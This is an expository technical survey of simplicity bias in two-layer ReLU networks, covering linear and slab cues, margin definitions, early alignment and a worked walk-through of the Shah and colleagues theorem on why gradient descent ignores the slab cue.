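# How two-layer networks learn when a linear and a nonlinear cue both predict the label

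## The network and the two kinds of cue

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to rely on the simplest pattern that predicts the label in their training data, even when other patterns predict it equally well. Much of the theory about it concerns networks with a single hidden layer, called two-layer networks, which are the smallest networks that can draw a nonlinear boundary between two classes. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) also give a practical reason for this focus, which is that theorists know a good deal about how wide two-layer networks train and where training ends, but have no comparably clear picture for deeper ones.

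In a small example, each input has two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, and a label y that is +1 or −1. The first coordinate equals the label. The second is 0 for every negative example, and +1 or −1 with equal chance for a positive one. The three possible inputs are therefore (−1, 0), which is negative, and (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are positive. A classifier can use the sign of x₁, which gives the straight-line boundary x₁ = 0. It can also use only x₂ and check whether it is far from 0, which takes two boundary points, such as ½ and −½. Both rules classify every example correctly.

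A classifier could also use both coordinates. The straight line x₁ = 0 lies at distance 1 from each of the three inputs. The bent line 2x₁ + |x₂| = ½ lies at distance 1.12, which is half the distance between a negative and a positive input, so no boundary can be farther from all three. The gain is small because x₁ already separates the classes widely. If x₁ is ±0.1 instead of ±1, the straight line is 0.1 from the data, while the best bent line is 0.51 away.

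Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) drew a similar picture in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* and reported that trained networks learn the straight boundary, even when the bent one has a much larger margin. They also proved a theorem to that effect for the example above with added noise coordinates.

The answer matters because a simple cue can stop predicting the label. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, list cases where models rely on shortcuts, from image backgrounds to applications in medicine, justice and facial recognition. Such a model can be accurate on average and still do no better than guessing where the shortcut is missing or reversed. Using both cues protects only partly against this. In the example, if x₁ becomes 0 for every input, the straight-line classifier has no information about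 the label, while the bent one still gets every label right from x₂. If x₁ changes sign instead, both classifiers get every label wrong, and only a rule that uses x₂ alone still works.

### The network

A two-layer network computes

f(x) = Σₖ aₖ φ(wₖ·x + bₖ)

and predicts the class from the sign of f(x). Each term of the sum is a neuron. The vector wₖ holds its hidden weights, the number bₖ is its bias, and aₖ is its output weight. The function φ is the activation. In most of the work it is the ReLU, φ(z) = max(0, z), and in some of it the leaky ReLU, φ(z) = max(z, αz) for a fixed α between 0 and 1.

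A ReLU neuron outputs zero on one side of a flat boundary in input space and increases linearly on the other. It is active on an input x when wₖ·x + bₖ is positive. The derivative φ′ is 1 where the neuron is active and 0 where it is not, so a ReLU neuron that is inactive on all the training data gets no gradient and does not change. With the leaky ReLU, φ′ is α instead of 0 where the neuron is inactive, so the derivative is never zero.

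Two neurons can represent the straight line in the example, since ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁) = x₁. Another two give |x₂| = ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(−x₂), so four neurons with biases can represent the bent line. If a wide network fails to find the bent line, the reason can't be a lack of capacity.

Many of the theorems leave out biases. In a bias-free network every bₖ is zero, so doubling the input doubles the output, and the boundary must run through the origin. The origin is at distance 1 from the input (−1, 0), so on these three points no bias-free network can have a boundary further from the data than the straight line is.

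Moving all three points a quarter of a unit to the left removes the obstacle, since the best bent line then becomes 2x₁ + |x₂| = 0. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) similarly placed the clusters in a Gaussian version of the example so that the optimal boundary passes through the origin. Gradient descent still ended with a straight boundary.

### Losses, training and the gradient of one neuron

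Training lowers a loss that depends on the output margin q = y·f(x), which is positive exactly when the prediction is right. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − q), is zero once q reaches 1. The logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−q)), shrinks as q grows but never reaches zero, so training can keep lowering it indefinitely by making the weights larger.

Gradient descent computes the gradient of the average loss L over the training set and moves every weight a small step against it. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does the same with a random batch of examples at each step. LaBonte and Muthukumar analyse the online variant, which uses new examples in every batch. Gradient flow is the limit of infinitely small steps, in which the weights follow a smooth path. Theorists like it because it is easier to analyse, but it doesn't show how many steps a real run would need.

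For one hidden neuron, the direction of movement under gradient descent is

−∂L/∂wₖ = average over i of [ s(qᵢ) · aₖ · φ′(wₖ·xᵢ + bₖ) · yᵢxᵢ ]

where s(q) is the steepness of the loss at q.

- **Steepness, s(qᵢ).** This sets how much example i still counts. For the hinge loss it is 1 while q is below 1 and 0 after that. For the logistic loss it is 1/(1 + e^q): one half when the output is zero, close to 0 when the example is confidently right, close to 1 when it is confidently wrong.
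- **Output weight, aₖ.** Its sign decides whether the neuron moves towards yᵢxᵢ or away from it, and its size sets the speed.
- **Gate, φ′.** A ReLU neuron responds only to the examples on which it is active.
- **Label times input, yᵢxᵢ.** This is the direction in which example i pushes.

The last factor already separates the two cues. In the example, yx is (1, 0) for the negative input and (1, 1) or (1, −1) for the positive ones. Every example pushes the first coordinate in the same direction. The negative examples don't push the second coordinate, and the two kinds of positive example push it in opposite directions.

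Whether the opposite pushes cancel depends on the gates. Take a bias-free ReLU neuron with positive output weight, and suppose all examples have the same steepness. A quarter of all examples fall on each positive input. If w = (1, 0), the neuron is active on both positive inputs, so the second coordinates cancel and the average push is proportional to (½, 0). If w = (0.2, 1), the neuron is active only on (1, 1), so the push is proportional to (¼, ¼) and the two cues gain equally. The formula alone therefore doesn't determine which cue prevails. The proofs have to control how the gates open and close over time, and each does so under its own assumptions about the data and the starting weights.

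Early in training, while f is close to zero, s is nearly the same for all examples, so the update to a neuron's weights does not depend on what the other neurons do. Training then moves each neuron's weights uphill on a fixed function of those weights, called the G-function, which is central to the first results on early training.

The gradient for each output weight aₖ is the average of s(qᵢ)·yᵢ·φ(wₖ·xᵢ + bₖ). LaBonte and Muthukumar train both layers. Shah and colleagues (in their theorem) and Vasudeva and colleagues train only the hidden layer and fix each aₖ at a random sign times a constant.

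### Linear cues, slab cues and other nonlinear rules

Shah and colleagues build their synthetic data from one-dimensional blocks, and much of the later work uses their terms. In a linear block, the positive examples are spread evenly from 0.1 to 1 and the negative ones from −1 to −0.1. A coordinate distributed this way is a linear cue. In a k-slab block, the two classes alternate across k separate intervals. The coordinate x₂ of the example is a 3-slab cue in its simplest form, with a positive slab at −1, a negative one at 0 and a positive one at +1.

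Shah and colleagues measure a cue's simplicity by the smallest number of linear pieces that a piecewise linear classifier needs to reach the best possible accuracy on that cue's coordinate alone. A linear cue needs one piece and a k-slab cue needs k − 1, so a 5-slab cue counts as simpler than a 7-slab cue. A cue is fully predictive if it is enough on its own to classify every example correctly. They also use a noisy linear cue, in which a fraction p of the points lands in the gap between −0.1 and 0.1 whatever the label, and the best accuracy from that cue falls to 1 − p/2.

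The gradient also depends on how strongly a cue's coordinate correlates with the label, which the piece count does not measure. In the example's 3-slab cue, both classes have average 0, so the coordinate has no correlation with the label. The same is true of other symmetric cues with an odd number of slabs, and the experiments use odd numbers such as 5 and 7. With an even number, some correlation remains, so the gradient would push in a consistent direction from the start even though the cue's boundary has several pieces.

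Other papers use different nonlinear cues. Morwani and colleagues allow a broad family of data distributions in which the coordinates are independent given the label. Only one coordinate is linearly separable, but at least one of the others determines the label through a nonlinear boundary.

In LaBonte and Muthukumar's data, the nonlinear rule is XOR. The coordinates are ±1 and the label is −x₁x₂, so neither x₁ nor x₂ alone gives any information about the label. Since counting pieces along one coordinate doesn't make sense for this rule, they compare degrees instead. The linear cue has degree one in the input and the XOR rule has degree two. Their linear cue is also weaker than the one in the example. It agrees with the label on most inputs but not all, while the XOR rule always predicts the label.

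A cue does not have to line up with a coordinate axis. Shah and colleagues rotate their data at random before training, and the theorems of the other two papers also hold for rotated data.

### Two meanings of "margin"

Papers in this area often say that a network has a large or a suboptimal margin. They don't all mean the same quantity.

*On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) defines the input margin as the smallest distance in input space that any training input must move to change the prediction. In the opening example, the input margin is 1 for the straight line and 1.12 for the bent one. Shah and colleagues use "margin" in the same sense.

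Multiplying all the weights and biases of a two-layer ReLU network by a positive constant c multiplies its output f by c² and changes no prediction, so a large output margin is meaningless in itself. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets*, therefore use the normalized margin, which for a two-layer network is the smallest output margin in the dataset divided by the sum of the squared weights.

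For a linear classifier through the origin the two quantities coincide. For a network with a hidden layer they can rank the same two solutions in opposite order. Take these two networks on the three points of the example:

- Straight: ReLU(x₁ + 1) − ReLU(1 − x₁)
- Bent: ReLU(2x₁ − ½) − ReLU(½ − 2x₁) + ReLU(x₂) + ReLU(−x₂)

| Network | Smallest output margin | Sum of squared weights | Normalized margin | Input margin |
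|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 2 | 6 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Bent | 2.5 | 14.5 | 0.17 | 1.12 |

The bent network's boundary is further from the data than the straight network's, but the bent network has more than twice the squared weight. Adjusting the output weights raises the straight network's normalized margin to about 0.35, the highest any two-layer ReLU network can reach on these points. A training method that maximized the normalized margin would therefore produce the straight boundary, while one that maximized the input margin would produce the bent one.

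The conflict depends on the spacing of the data. With x₁ at ±0.1, a network that uses only x₁ can reach a normalized margin of at most 0.05, while the function 2|x₂| − 1 reaches 0.1. Both measures now favour the slab cue. This is why Morwani and colleagues assume a linear gap of at least 1 on each side in their main theorem.

Most theorems about the end of training concern the normalized margin. Once a network trained by gradient flow on the logistic loss classifies every training example correctly and the loss is low, the loss goes to zero and the weights grow without bound. Their direction converges to a stationary point (a KKT point) of the margin-maximization problem, though not necessarily to a maximum. Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li proved this in 2019, and Ziwei Ji and Matus Telgarsky strengthened the result in 2020.

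A network at a KKT point also need not have a good input margin. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, consider nearly orthogonal inputs of length √d in d dimensions, with the number of examples proportional to d. Some two-layer network classifies these inputs robustly, so that flipping a prediction takes a perturbation of order √d. But at every KKT point, a perturbation of constant size is enough to flip the prediction on any example, and the same perturbation works for all examples, up to sign.

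Even where the two margins agree, gradient descent can converge slowly. Smorodinsky and colleagues study the smallest case, with two neurons and two training points, −1 and 1, on a line. Gradient descent moves the boundary to the midpoint, but for almost every initialization the remaining error shrinks like 1/ln(t) after t steps. Halving the error reached after t steps therefore takes about t² steps in total.

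### Small starting weights, rich and lazy training

The same network can train on the same data in two different ways, depending on its starting weights. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, named one of them lazy training. If the starting weights are large but the initial output is kept moderate, a tiny relative change in the weights is enough to fit the labels, and the gates hardly change. The network then behaves like its linear approximation around the starting weights. This amounts to a kernel method, that is, a linear classifier on a fixed set of features, which are determined by the random starting weights and not by the data.

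With small initialization, the output starts close to zero, and the weights have to grow many times over to fit the data. In this rich regime, the weights also change direction as they grow, so the features come to depend on the data. Chizat and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network on labels generated by a three-neuron network. When the weights started small, the hidden neurons aligned with the three true directions. The network also fitted the training data from large starting weights, but the weights barely moved, and in 100 dimensions its test error rose with the starting scale.

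Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, worked out the whole transition between the two regimes for linear regression in which each coefficient is a difference of two squared weights. From very large starting weights (the kernel limit), gradient flow finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. From very small ones (the rich limit), it finds the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values, which tends to use few coordinates. If only r of d coefficients matter, learning takes on the order of r·log d examples from small starting weights and on the order of d from large ones. The preference for few coordinates closely resembles simplicity bias, though all the coordinates in this model are linear cues. Getting close to the rich limit can require exponentially small starting weights, so many experiments probably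 fall somewhere between the two limits.

Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024), in *Get rich quick*, show that the relative scale of the two layers, not just the overall scale, can push a network towards the lazy or rich regime, even when all the weights are small. They treat lazy and rich as the ends of a spectrum and measure a network's place on it by how much its kernel changes during training.

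A network can be in the rich regime without tiny initial weights. Morwani and colleagues start each neuron with hidden weights and bias of total length 1, and put the network in the rich regime by dividing its output by the number of neurons. In the theorem of Shah and colleagues, the initial hidden weights shrink as the dimension grows. Lyu and colleagues choose small initialization to avoid the lazy regime. Morwani and colleagues also have results for the lazy regime, but these require a much more specialized dataset.

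## 2017–2020: Early training looks linear

Before 2020, most researchers in this area saw simplicity bias as good news because it offered an explanation for why large networks generalize. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues had shown that these networks can fit even random labels, so they have enough capacity to memorize a training set. Yet when trained on real data, they usually predict new examples well. In *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) proposed that this happens because SGD first finds a simple classifier that generalizes, then keeps it while adding more complicated parts.

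### Data that a straight line separates

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, studied a model without a hidden layer. Gradient descent trains a linear classifier w·x with the logistic loss, on data that some straight boundary through the origin separates. Usually many boundaries do so. The weights grow forever, and the theorem gives their direction:

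w(t) = ŵ ln t + ρ(t)

Here ŵ is the shortest vector with yᵢ ŵ·xᵢ ≥ 1 for every example, and ρ(t) grows at most like ln ln t. So w converges in direction to ŵ, the maximum-margin classifier, from any starting point and with any small enough step size.

This happens because the steepness of the logistic loss shrinks like e^(−q) for large output margins q. As the weights grow, the examples closest to the boundary increasingly dominate the gradient, and w ends up as a positive combination of those examples alone. The loss falls like 1/t, but the direction of w converges much more slowly, with an error that falls like 1/ln t for almost all datasets. Soudry and colleagues also point out that other optimizers, such as Adam, lead to a different bias.

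In the opening example, ŵ is (1, 0), which gives the straight boundary x₁ = 0. But a linear model can't represent a slab cue, so this theorem only covers the choice among straight boundaries.

Brutzkus, Globerson and colleagues (2017), in *SGD Learns Over-parameterized Networks that Provably Generalize on Linearly Separable Data*, added the hidden layer. Half of their leaky ReLU neurons have output weight v and the other half −v, and SGD trains only the hidden weights, on the hinge loss, one example at a time. The inputs have length at most 1, and some vector w* satisfies y w*·x ≥ 1 on all the data. With v and the starting weights scaled to the width, SGD reaches zero training loss after at most

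‖w*‖²/α² + O(‖w*‖²/min(η, √η))

nonzero updates, where η is the step size and α is the slope of the leaky ReLU on its inactive side. The number of neurons does not appear in the bound.

The proof adapts the classical perceptron proof. It compares the hidden weights with a target in which every neuron has weights w* or −w*, depending on the sign of its output weight. Each update increases the inner product of the hidden weights and the target by at least a fixed amount, because even an inactive leaky ReLU neuron passes on a fraction α of the gradient. The length of the hidden weights grows only like the square root of the number of updates. Since an inner product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, the updates must stop. For the ordinary ReLU, α is 0, so the argument fails, and Brutzkus and colleagues show that bad local minima exist.

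The final network depends only on the starting weights and the examples that caused an update. If at most M of the n training examples caused an update, the test error is at most of order M·ln(n)/n, again regardless of the network's width. In an experiment on images of the handwritten digits 3 and 5, networks with 10, 100 and 1,000 hidden neurons all reached zero training loss and generalized well.

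The theorem doesn't establish that the learned function is linear, because it only bounds the test error. In the opening example, the straight and the bent boundary both have zero test error, so both satisfy the bound. In a footnote, the authors describe a trained network as only "approximately" linear because they checked it on a grid of limited resolution.

### The G-function and early alignment

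In *Gradient Descent Quantizes ReLU Network Features*, Maennel, Bousquet and Gelly (2018) worked out how individual neurons behave at the start of training from small initialization. The derivation below omits biases, but adding a constant input of 1 turns each bias into an ordinary weight.

While the weights are tiny, f(x) is close to zero on every example. Expanding the loss on one example around f = 0 gives

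ℓ(f, y) = ℓ(0, y) − c·y·f + terms of order f²

where c is ½ for the logistic loss and 1 for the hinge loss and for the squared loss ½(f − y)². Averaging over n examples and dropping the terms of order f² gives

L ≈ L₀ − (c/n) Σᵢ yᵢ f(xᵢ)

The next step is to insert f(x) = Σₖ aₖ φ(wₖ·x) and swap the two sums:

L ≈ L₀ − Σₖ aₖ G(wₖ), with G(w) = (c/n) Σᵢ yᵢ φ(w·xᵢ)

Each neuron now has its own term in the loss, and no term contains the weights of two neurons. The neurons have decoupled, and they affect each other only through the terms of order f². Under gradient flow,

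dwₖ/dt = aₖ ∇G(wₖ) and daₖ/dt = G(wₖ)

so each neuron climbs its own aₖG(wₖ), and the data alone fix the function G. (Maennel and colleagues sum over the examples instead of averaging, and their definition lacks a minus sign that their update formulas need.)

For the ReLU, doubling w doubles G(w). It follows that aₖ² and ‖wₖ‖² grow at the same rate. If they are equal at the start they stay equal, and aₖ keeps its sign sₖ. Writing wₖ as a length rₖ times a unit vector uₖ separates the motion into two parts:

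duₖ/dt = sₖ · (the part of ∇G(uₖ) perpendicular to uₖ)

d(ln rₖ)/dt = sₖ · G(uₖ)

The equation for a neuron's direction does not include its length, so a neuron turns at the same speed however small it is. But growing from a starting size λ to ordinary size takes time of order ln(1/λ). If λ is small enough, the neurons finish turning in a first stage, called early alignment, before the loss falls noticeably.

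The neurons gather in a few directions because G is piecewise linear. The weight space splits into cones, and a neuron is active on the same training examples throughout a cone. The gradient of G in each cone is therefore a constant vector D, equal to c/n times the sum of yᵢxᵢ over the active examples. A neuron turns towards D if its output weight is positive and towards −D if it is negative. If that direction lies inside the cone, the neuron settles there. Otherwise it moves to another cone with a different target direction, or slides along the boundary between two cones. It can't cycle, because sₖG(uₖ) keeps rising. A neuron that is inactive on every example stops moving and stays small.

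The number of cones depends only on the data. For n examples in d dimensions, it is at most of order n^d, and in practice Maennel and colleagues found far fewer resting directions. Widening the network puts more neurons on each direction but does not create new directions. In an example from *Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU Networks with Small Initialization* (2023), 50 neurons in the plane first turned to one of two directions or became inactive. The loss fell only afterwards, in two sharp drops. According to the overview *Compressive Sensing* (2026), whether anything similar holds for networks with more than two layers seems to be wide open.

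A network whose neurons' weights point in only a few directions can still compute a nonlinear function. Maennel and colleagues trained a network of 200 neurons on five inputs on a line, with target values 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. Small starting weights led to a zigzag of straight segments joining the points, while large starting weights led to a much more irregular curve.

The few directions that neurons turn towards do not always favour a linear cue. Suppose x₁ in the opening example is ±γ instead of ±1, and the network is a bias-free ReLU network. With γ = 2, practically every neuron turns to (1, 0) or (−1, 0), and after alignment the output depends on x₁ alone. With γ = 0.1, about 97% of the neurons with positive output weight turn towards (0.1, 1) or (0.1, −1), almost along the slab coordinate. These neurons also grow in length at five times the exponential rate of those that align with x₁. Neurons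 can settle in such directions whenever γ is below 1, and they grow faster there than along x₁ when γ is below about 0.58. The network learns the linear cue first only if that cue separates the classes widely enough, or if the data have extra structure, such as the symmetry that a 2021 proof uses.

Maennel and colleagues also proved that, as λ goes to zero, the fully trained network approaches one of finitely many functions that depend only on the data, though they call the last part of the argument a "physicist's proof". They warn that the limit is too strict to describe practice. For example, if all the targets are positive and the inputs are short, only one resting direction exists, and the network ends up equivalent to a single neuron, which usually can't fit the data. With small but nonzero starting weights, some neurons are still pointing elsewhere when the loss begins to fall, and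 they can grow later. The network may therefore still learn a cue later in training even if early alignment favored the other one.

### How much of the early performance is linear?

Nakkiran and colleagues looked at predictions instead of weights. Let F be the network's prediction, L that of a linear classifier, and Y the label. The mutual information I(F;Y) is the number of bits that F reveals about the label. The conditional version I(F;Y|L) is the number of bits that F still reveals to someone who already knows L. Their measure is the difference:

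μ = I(F;Y) − I(F;Y|L)

The ratio μ/I(F;Y) is the share of the network's performance that the linear classifier explains. It equals 1 if the network adds nothing to the linear prediction. Nakkiran and colleagues computed it at the step where the network first performed as well as the linear classifier. For comparison, they also computed it with an equally accurate classifier that makes its mistakes at random.

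| Task | Accuracy of the best linear classifier | Share explained by the linear classifier | Share explained by the random one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 0–4 against 5–9 | 87% | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-10 photos, animals against objects | 75% | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| CIFAR-10 photos, first five classes against last five | 58% | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| Sinusoid in 100 dimensions | 80% | 0.74 | 0.27 |

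(The main text of the paper gives 0.80 and 0.31 for the third task, but in the paper's own table they belong to the second.)

The linear classifier explains much more than the random one in every row. The authors attribute the early gains "almost entirely" to linear learning, but these ratios leave a fifth to a quarter of the gains unexplained. The third row is the weakest evidence, since a classifier with 58% accuracy provides only about 0.02 bits of information about the label, and for this task the authors trained the linear classifier to imitate the network. The image experiments also used convolutional networks with more than two layers. Finally, the measure covers only predictions on the data, and the authors stress that the network's boundary can be very complex elsewhere, even in this phase.

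After the linear phase, the networks kept improving while μ stayed roughly level, so they retained what they had learned first. On the third task, an 18-layer network then reached more than 90% accuracy. The sinusoid task is the closest to a choice between two cues. Its label is the sign of w·x + sin(w′·x), with w and w′ perpendicular. But the two parts are complementary, because the linear part alone gets only 80% right and any further improvement requires the sine.

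### A proof for high-dimensional inputs

Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *The Surprising Simplicity of the Early-Time Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, proved that early training of a two-layer network follows a linear model. Their assumptions concern the inputs much more than the labels:

- The dimension d is large. Each input is a linear transformation of a vector whose coordinates are independent, with mean zero and light tails.
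- The variances of the input coordinates add up to d, and no direction has more than a constant variance.
- The number of examples and the number of neurons are both at least of order d^(1+α), for some α between 0 and ¼.
- The labels lie between −1 and 1 but are otherwise arbitrary, and the loss is the squared loss.
- The neurons start in pairs that cancel, so the initial output is exactly zero.

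Suppose gradient descent trains only the hidden layer, with step size η. Then with high probability the network stays close to a linear model, trained with the same step size, for every step up to

T = c·d·ln(d)/η

where c is a constant. The mean squared difference between the two is at most of the order of a negative power of d. If the inputs also vary by at least a constant amount in every direction, the linear model has almost reached its optimum by step T. The match then lasts for as long as there is anything linear left to learn. When the output layer trains too, the simple model needs one extra feature that depends on the length of x. In high dimensions all inputs have nearly the same length, so this feature often makes no visible difference.

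The mechanism differs from early alignment because the starting weights are not small. Early in training, the network acts approximately as a kernel method whose kernel depends mainly on the angle between two inputs. In high dimensions, two random inputs are almost perpendicular, so the kernel is close to its first-order expansion in the cosine of the angle, which amounts to the kernel of a linear model. The network may stop acting as a kernel method later in training.

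In an experiment with 50 dimensions, 256 neurons and 20,000 training examples, the losses of the network and the linear model were indistinguishable for the first 1,000 steps. By then the linear model had finished learning, but the network continued to improve.

The theorem does not cover the opening example, even with many noise coordinates added, because x₁ and x₂ are not independent. They are uncorrelated, but x₂ is 0 exactly when x₁ is −1. One dependent pair among many coordinates would probably change the angles between inputs very little, though, so the early match with a linear model likely holds there too.

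### Data on which the network never gets past linear regression

In the master's thesis *Convergence Analysis of Neural Networks*, Holzmüller (2019) proved that on some one-dimensional data, training never reaches the nonlinear phase. Holzmüller and Steinwart (2020) improved the result in *Training Two-Layer ReLU Networks with Gradient Descent is Inconsistent*. In the journal version, Holzmüller and Steinwart (2022) attributed the failure to the biases, which gradient descent cannot move far from their starting value of zero.

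A neuron with a single input has a kink where its activation switches on. If all biases start at zero, all the kinks start at x = 0, and the network is linear on each side of it. To fit a curve on the positive side, gradient descent has to move some kinks among the data points there. But under the usual random initialization, the output weights change faster than the biases, so the slopes on the two sides adjust faster than the kinks move.

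Suppose that no data lie near zero, and that the best-fitting line on each side passes through the origin. The network can then fit both lines by adjusting only its slopes, and the gradient vanishes once it does. It has carried out two separate linear regressions, and it stays there however long training continues. With m neurons and a small enough step size, the probability of any other outcome is at most of order m^(−γ), for any γ below ½, so wider networks get stuck more reliably.

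One example has six points: (−3, −1), (−2, 2), (−1, −1), (1, 1), (2, −2) and (3, 1). The best-fitting line for the three points on each side of x = 0 is y = 0, so the trained network predicts roughly zero at every point. Six neurons could fit all the points exactly.

The condition on the lines is special, although adding three well-chosen points can make any one-dimensional dataset without a point at zero satisfy it. Holzmüller and Steinwart expect that starting the kinks at random positions and making the hidden layer learn faster would help. Their theorem also concerns regression with a single input, so no linear cue competes with the nonlinear pattern. Still, it shows that gradient descent can permanently miss a nonlinear pattern, even when the network is large enough to represent it and there is nothing else to learn.

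In the experiments where networks moved beyond the linear phase, the linear rule had left errors that kept the gradient large. A fully predictive linear cue leaves no such errors, so training with the hinge loss can stop before the network uses the nonlinear cue. With the logistic loss, the network could still start using it late in training. The results up to this point show what a network learns first, but not whether it ever learns a nonlinear cue when the linear one is already enough.

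## 2020: A proof that the slab cue is ignored

Shah and colleagues proved that a two-layer ReLU network trained on one dataset with a linear and a slab cue learns to classify almost perfectly while making practically no use of the slab. Their theorem gives the size of the trained weights on each coordinate, so unlike the test-error bound of Brutzkus and colleagues, it also determines which boundary the network learned.

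### The dataset and the theorem

The dataset, which Shah and colleagues call LSN for linear, slab and noise, is the opening example with added noise coordinates. Both labels are equally likely. Coordinate x₁ is the linear cue and x₂ is the 3-slab cue. The other d − 2 coordinates, x₃, …, x_d, are independent standard normal variables, whatever the label.

Each input is almost entirely noise. In 2,500 dimensions, the two cues together contribute less than a thousandth of an input's average squared length.

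The network has m ReLU neurons and no biases. Each output weight a is +1/√m or −1/√m with equal chance and never changes, so gradient descent trains only the hidden weights, on the hinge loss. The theorem needs these conditions:

- The number of examples is at least Cd² and at most d^α/C, for a constant C and some α above 2. Each step uses a new batch, and the whole run is a single pass over the data.
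- The dimension d is at least of order √m·ln m. This allows far more neurons than dimensions, although one step of the proof assumes that m is at most of order d/ln d.
- The hidden weights start as independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1/(d·m·ln⁴d). (A lemma in the appendix has ln²d instead, but its bounds need ln⁴d.)
- The step size η is at least of order 1/√(ln d).

After a constant number of steps, the test error is at most an inverse power of d, and the weights of every hidden neuron satisfy the following bounds, where c is a constant and O(z) means at most a constant times z. Both statements hold with a probability that approaches 1 as d grows.

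| Part of the neuron's weights | Size after training |
|---|---|
| Linear coordinate, \|w₁\| | (2/√m)·(1 − c/√(ln d)) + O(1/(√(dm)·ln d)) |
| Slab coordinate, \|w₂\| | O(1/(√(dm)·ln d)) |
| All noise coordinates together, length of (w₃, …, w_d) | O(1/(√m·ln d)) |

The slab bound is the noise bound divided by √d. The theorem therefore allows the slab coordinate no more weight than an average noise coordinate, even though the slab predicts every label and the noise is unrelated to the label.

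The sign of w₁ matches the sign of the neuron's output weight. About m/2 neurons have w₁ ≈ 2/√m and output weight 1/√m, and the other half have both signs reversed. Adding them up gives

f(x) ≈ ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁) = x₁

so the network has learned the straight boundary. If x₁ became 0 at test time, the slab would not rescue the prediction, because the leftover noise weights would influence the output much more than the slab weight.

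### The gradient at the start: ½ against 0.2/√d

While every output margin is below 1, the hinge loss has steepness 1 on every example. Each neuron therefore follows the G-function exactly, and the neurons stay decoupled throughout the run the theorem covers.

The push on the linear coordinate w₁ (the update divided by the step size) equals a times the fraction of examples on which the neuron is active. At the start, on almost every example, noise determines whether the neuron is active, so this fraction is close to ½ and the push is close to a/2.

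On the slab coordinate, the contributions of two positive inputs with the same noise and opposite slab values cancel unless the slab value determines whether the neuron is active. When it does, the neuron is active only on the input whose slab value has the same sign as w₂, so the remaining contribution is proportional to a and has the sign of a·w₂.

How often the slab switches a gate depends on the noise. Let σ be the length of the neuron's noise weights. The noise then adds a normal variable with standard deviation σ to w·x. If Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable lies below z, the average pushes are

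push on w₁ = (a/4) · [ 2 + Φ((w₁ + w₂)/σ) + Φ((w₁ − w₂)/σ) − 2Φ(w₁/σ) ]

push on w₂ = (a/4) · [ Φ((w₁ + w₂)/σ) − Φ((w₁ − w₂)/σ) ]

When w₂ is much smaller than σ, the last three terms in the first bracket nearly cancel, and the second formula simplifies to

push on w₂ ≈ a · h(w₁/σ) · w₂/(2σ)

where h is the normal density, with h(0) = 0.40. All the weights start with the same variance, so a typical slab weight has size σ/√d. The push on it is then 0.2/√d times the output weight.

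In 2,500 dimensions, √d is 50 and the estimate is 0.2/50 = 0.004. The exact formulas give the same value. For a neuron with w₁ = w₂ = σ/50, the slab bracket is Φ(0.04) − Φ(0) = 0.5160 − 0.5000 = 0.0160, and a quarter of that is 0.0040. The linear bracket is 2 + 0.5160 + 0.5000 − 2 × 0.5080 = 2.0000, and a quarter of that is 0.5000. The push on the linear coordinate is therefore 125 times the push on the slab coordinate. In general the ratio is about 2.5√d, so it doubles when the dimension quadruples.

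These are averages over the data distribution, and a real batch deviates from them. With d² = 6.25 million examples, the standard error of either push is about 0.0002. With 2,500 examples it is 0.01, which is enough to hide the slab's push but not the linear one.

### Why the slab weight stops growing

The push on w₂ is proportional to w₂, so w₂ could grow exponentially even from a small start. It stays small because the other factor in the push, h(w₁/σ), becomes tiny once w₁ is several times σ.

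The table shows one neuron with a positive output weight in 2,500 dimensions, with step size 1. Both w₁ and w₂ start one standard deviation above zero. The numbers come from the formulas above, ignoring sampling error, and the weights are in units of 1/√m.

| Steps | Linear weight | Slab weight | Output margin of the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.0043 | 0.25 |
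| 2 | 1.0 | 0.0043 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.0043 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.0043 | 1.00 |

After one step the linear weight is more than 20 times σ. The neuron is now active on nearly all positive inputs and no negative ones, so the two slab values cancel. A neuron with negative output weight becomes inactive on all positive inputs, so it gets no slab push. Both kinds of neuron still get the full linear push of a/2, because each is active on half of the data.

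The slab weight did grow 13-fold in the first step, however. Shah and colleagues remark that the slab weights "do not change much from their initial value", which is true for small steps but not for the large ones in their theorem. With infinitely small steps, dividing the equation for w₂ by the one for w₁ gives

d(ln |w₂|)/dw₁ = h(w₁/σ)/σ

For a neuron with positive output weight, w₁ grows from about 0 to many times σ, and over that range the integral of the right-hand side is half the area under the bell curve, or ½. The slab weight therefore grows by a factor of e^½ ≈ 1.65 in total. For a neuron with negative output weight, the slab weight shrinks by the same factor.

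Each step of size η adds η/4 to the output margin of every example. After about 4/η steps the margins reach 1, and once all of them are above 1, the hinge gradient is exactly zero. The linear cue alone has brought the loss to zero, so the slab weights get no further updates.

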